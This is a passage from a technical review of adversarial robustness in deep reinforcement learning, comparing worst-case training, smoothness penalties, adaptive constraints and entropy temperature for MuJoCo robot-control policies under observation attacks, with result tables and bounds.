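| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training reduced the return by 32 to 72 per cent when there was no attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the adversary lowering the objective most for fragile policies, which creates valleys between robust ones. Gradient ascent can then stop at a robust but poor policy, even though a better robust policy exists. In a problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the initial policies ended at a poor solution.

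BARPO replaces the most damaging adversary with one that changes the policy's action distribution as much as possible, and mixes in ordinary training. Even without the ordinary training, its return when there was no attack was 75 to 156 per cent higher than with worst-case training, so much of the loss in return from worst-case training was avoidable.

The theory behind this explanation relies on strong assumptions. The convergence theorem assumes that policy gradients and the distribution of visited states are Lipschitz in the parameters of the policy and adversary, so it implies nothing about $L_V$. The theorem also assumes local strong convexity, and it guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

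The assumption that misreadings never change the best action is even harder to meet when actions are continuous. In the running example, $s'=1.2s+a$ with reward $-|s|$, the best action is $-1.2s$, so every misreading changes it. The assumption would then hold only if there were no observation errors. The MuJoCo results remain valid as experiments, but the proof that the same policy maximizes both robustness and return does not apply to such tasks.

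### Robustness as a constraint

Andam and colleagues connect the smoothness penalty to methods that penalise bad actions. By the performance difference lemma, the loss under attack depends on the advantages of the actions that the attacked policy takes, in the states that it visits. Training data come from the unattacked policy, which visits different states. Correcting for this difference gives

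$$\text{loss}\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{wc}})\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst adversary, $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states that the unattacked policy visits and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The first term is the objective of an existing method called Radial, which penalises misreadings that lead to below-average actions. The second is the smoothness penalty. A similar bound covers WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a high worst-case value. The proofs need bounded rewards but no Lipschitz environment.

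The bound is a reason to combine the two terms. In tests by Andam and colleagues on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, adding the smoothness penalty improved both methods under every attack. On Walker2d, the penalty raised WocaR-RL's lowest return under attack from 185 to 4,444 but lowered its return without an attack from 6,403 to 4,800.

The method also replaces the fixed penalty weight with a constraint that the estimated loss must stay below a chosen share of the current return. The weight rises when the estimate exceeds this limit and falls otherwise. Enforced exactly, the constraint would be extremely strict. At $\gamma=0.99$, a share of 20 per cent allows an average total variation distance of at most 0.001, even for a policy that earns the largest possible reward at every step. The implementation therefore drops some terms, uses the largest observed reward instead of the largest possible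 one and rescales the gradients, which makes training practical but removes the guarantee.

Andam and colleagues tested each method on each task against 2,328 trained attackers. Compared with a fixed smoothness penalty, the adaptive version raised the lowest return under attack from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d and from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the lowest return fell slightly, from 1,129 to 1,074, and the return without an attack fell from 3,555 to 2,276. The adaptive Hopper policy lost 53 per cent of its return under attack, despite a tolerance of 20 per cent.

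Two features of the test limit the conclusions these figures support. Andam and colleagues selected one policy per method partly for its performance under attack, so the results show what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical run produces. They also ran the final policies deterministically, and the total variation bound is uninformative for a deterministic policy.

### When a flatter policy makes the value function steeper

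The running example shows how a smoothness penalty can remove useful feedback. Let the policy be $a=-ks$, let $\gamma=0.9$, and let training minimise the discounted cost plus $0.9k$. The second term is a smoothness penalty, because a misreading of size $\varepsilon$ changes the action by $k\varepsilon$. For $k\le1.2$, a run that starts at distance $d_0$ from zero has the total objective

$$\frac{d_0}{0.9k-0.08}+0.9k .$$

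The best $k$ depends on where training starts:

| Starting distance $d_0$ | Learned slope $k$ | $L_V$ | Loss from one push of 0.01 | Loss from misreading by 0.01 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.108 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.116 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

If training episodes start far from zero, weak feedback leads to a high cost, and the penalty does not change the policy. If they start close to zero, training removes most of the policy's feedback to reduce the penalty. This makes the value function ten times as steep and increases even the loss from sensor errors. The return in the training environment would barely reveal the problem, since the cost from a start at 0.01 rises only from 0.01 to 0.1.

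Training on the worst-case return would avoid this in the example. Both the cost without errors and the loss from misreadings are smallest at $k=1.2$, so the policy would keep its feedback. The smoothness penalty would help a policy that overcorrects, with $k$ above 1.2, by reducing the overshoot.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy in a smooth environment has a smooth value function, which might seem to rule out such a conflict. Their constant is

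$$L_V\le L_Q+\frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

for rewards between $-1$ and 1, where $L_\pi$ and the transition constant inside $L_Q$ use the $L_1$ distance between distributions. Lowering $L_\pi$ lowers this upper bound, but the true constant can rise underneath it.

How often this happens in trained robots is unknown. The experiments in this section compare returns, and none measures the steepness of both a policy and its value function. The traffic-light test comes closest, because it exposed the same controllers to noisy observations and to changes in the environment, and the penalty helped with both. Young and Pugeault measured how fast trajectories separate and how much sensor noise reduces return, but not the steepness of the policy. A direct test would displace the true state and the observation separately, by the same amount, before and after adding a smoothness penalty.

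### Comparison with a higher temperature

Raising the temperature also makes a policy change more gradually, but the guarantee and the cost differ:

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost in return without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature $\alpha$ | Total variation of at most $L_Q\varepsilon/(2\alpha)$, for an exact softmax policy that keeps its random actions | At most $\alpha\ln\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/(1-\gamma)$ |
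| Smoothness penalty | A bound on the loss, if the remaining change in the policy is certified in every state | No general limit; 42 per cent for SAC on HalfCheetah, almost none on Walker2d |
| Bounded network | A limit on the change in action for every input | No general limit; 1.6 per cent on Humanoid |
| Soft worst-case training (VALT) | Convergence to a soft worst-case value, for a fixed policy and exact backups | No general limit; 45 per cent for VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah |
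| Worst-case action rule | The chosen action is worth at least its worst value over the possible states, if $Q$ is correct | None on CartPole, severe on the small grid |

Only the temperature comes with a bound on the lost return, but that bound can be almost as large as the whole return. The temperature's smoothness guarantee also depends on $L_Q$, whereas a bounded network limits the policy's steepness directly. The network bound still holds when the operator removes the random actions.

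A smoothness penalty can act like a higher temperature if the policy learns its own noise level. For a Gaussian policy with one action and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at both readings, the penalty is

$$\frac{\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Some methods penalise the KL divergence between a Gaussian policy's action distributions at the true and perturbed states. Training can reduce this penalty by making the mean action $\mu$ less sensitive to the state or by increasing the standard deviation $\sigma$. If a perturbation shifts the mean action by 0.1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 0.005 without making the mean less sensitive. A deterministic controller that uses the mean action would be just as sensitive as before. Fixing $\sigma$, or penalising the change in the mean directly, avoids this problem.

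SAC's ordinary entropy bonus did not reliably protect policies against false observations in tests by Nakanishi and colleagues. Plain SAC lost little return on Hopper but nearly all of it on Walker2d, and its return became negative on HalfCheetah and Ant. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that maximum-entropy training may explain the Hopper result, but the robustness theorems for such training do not cover false observations in a deterministic simulator. The comparison did not vary the temperature, so it does not show whether a much higher one would have protected the other three robots, or how much it would have reduced their return.
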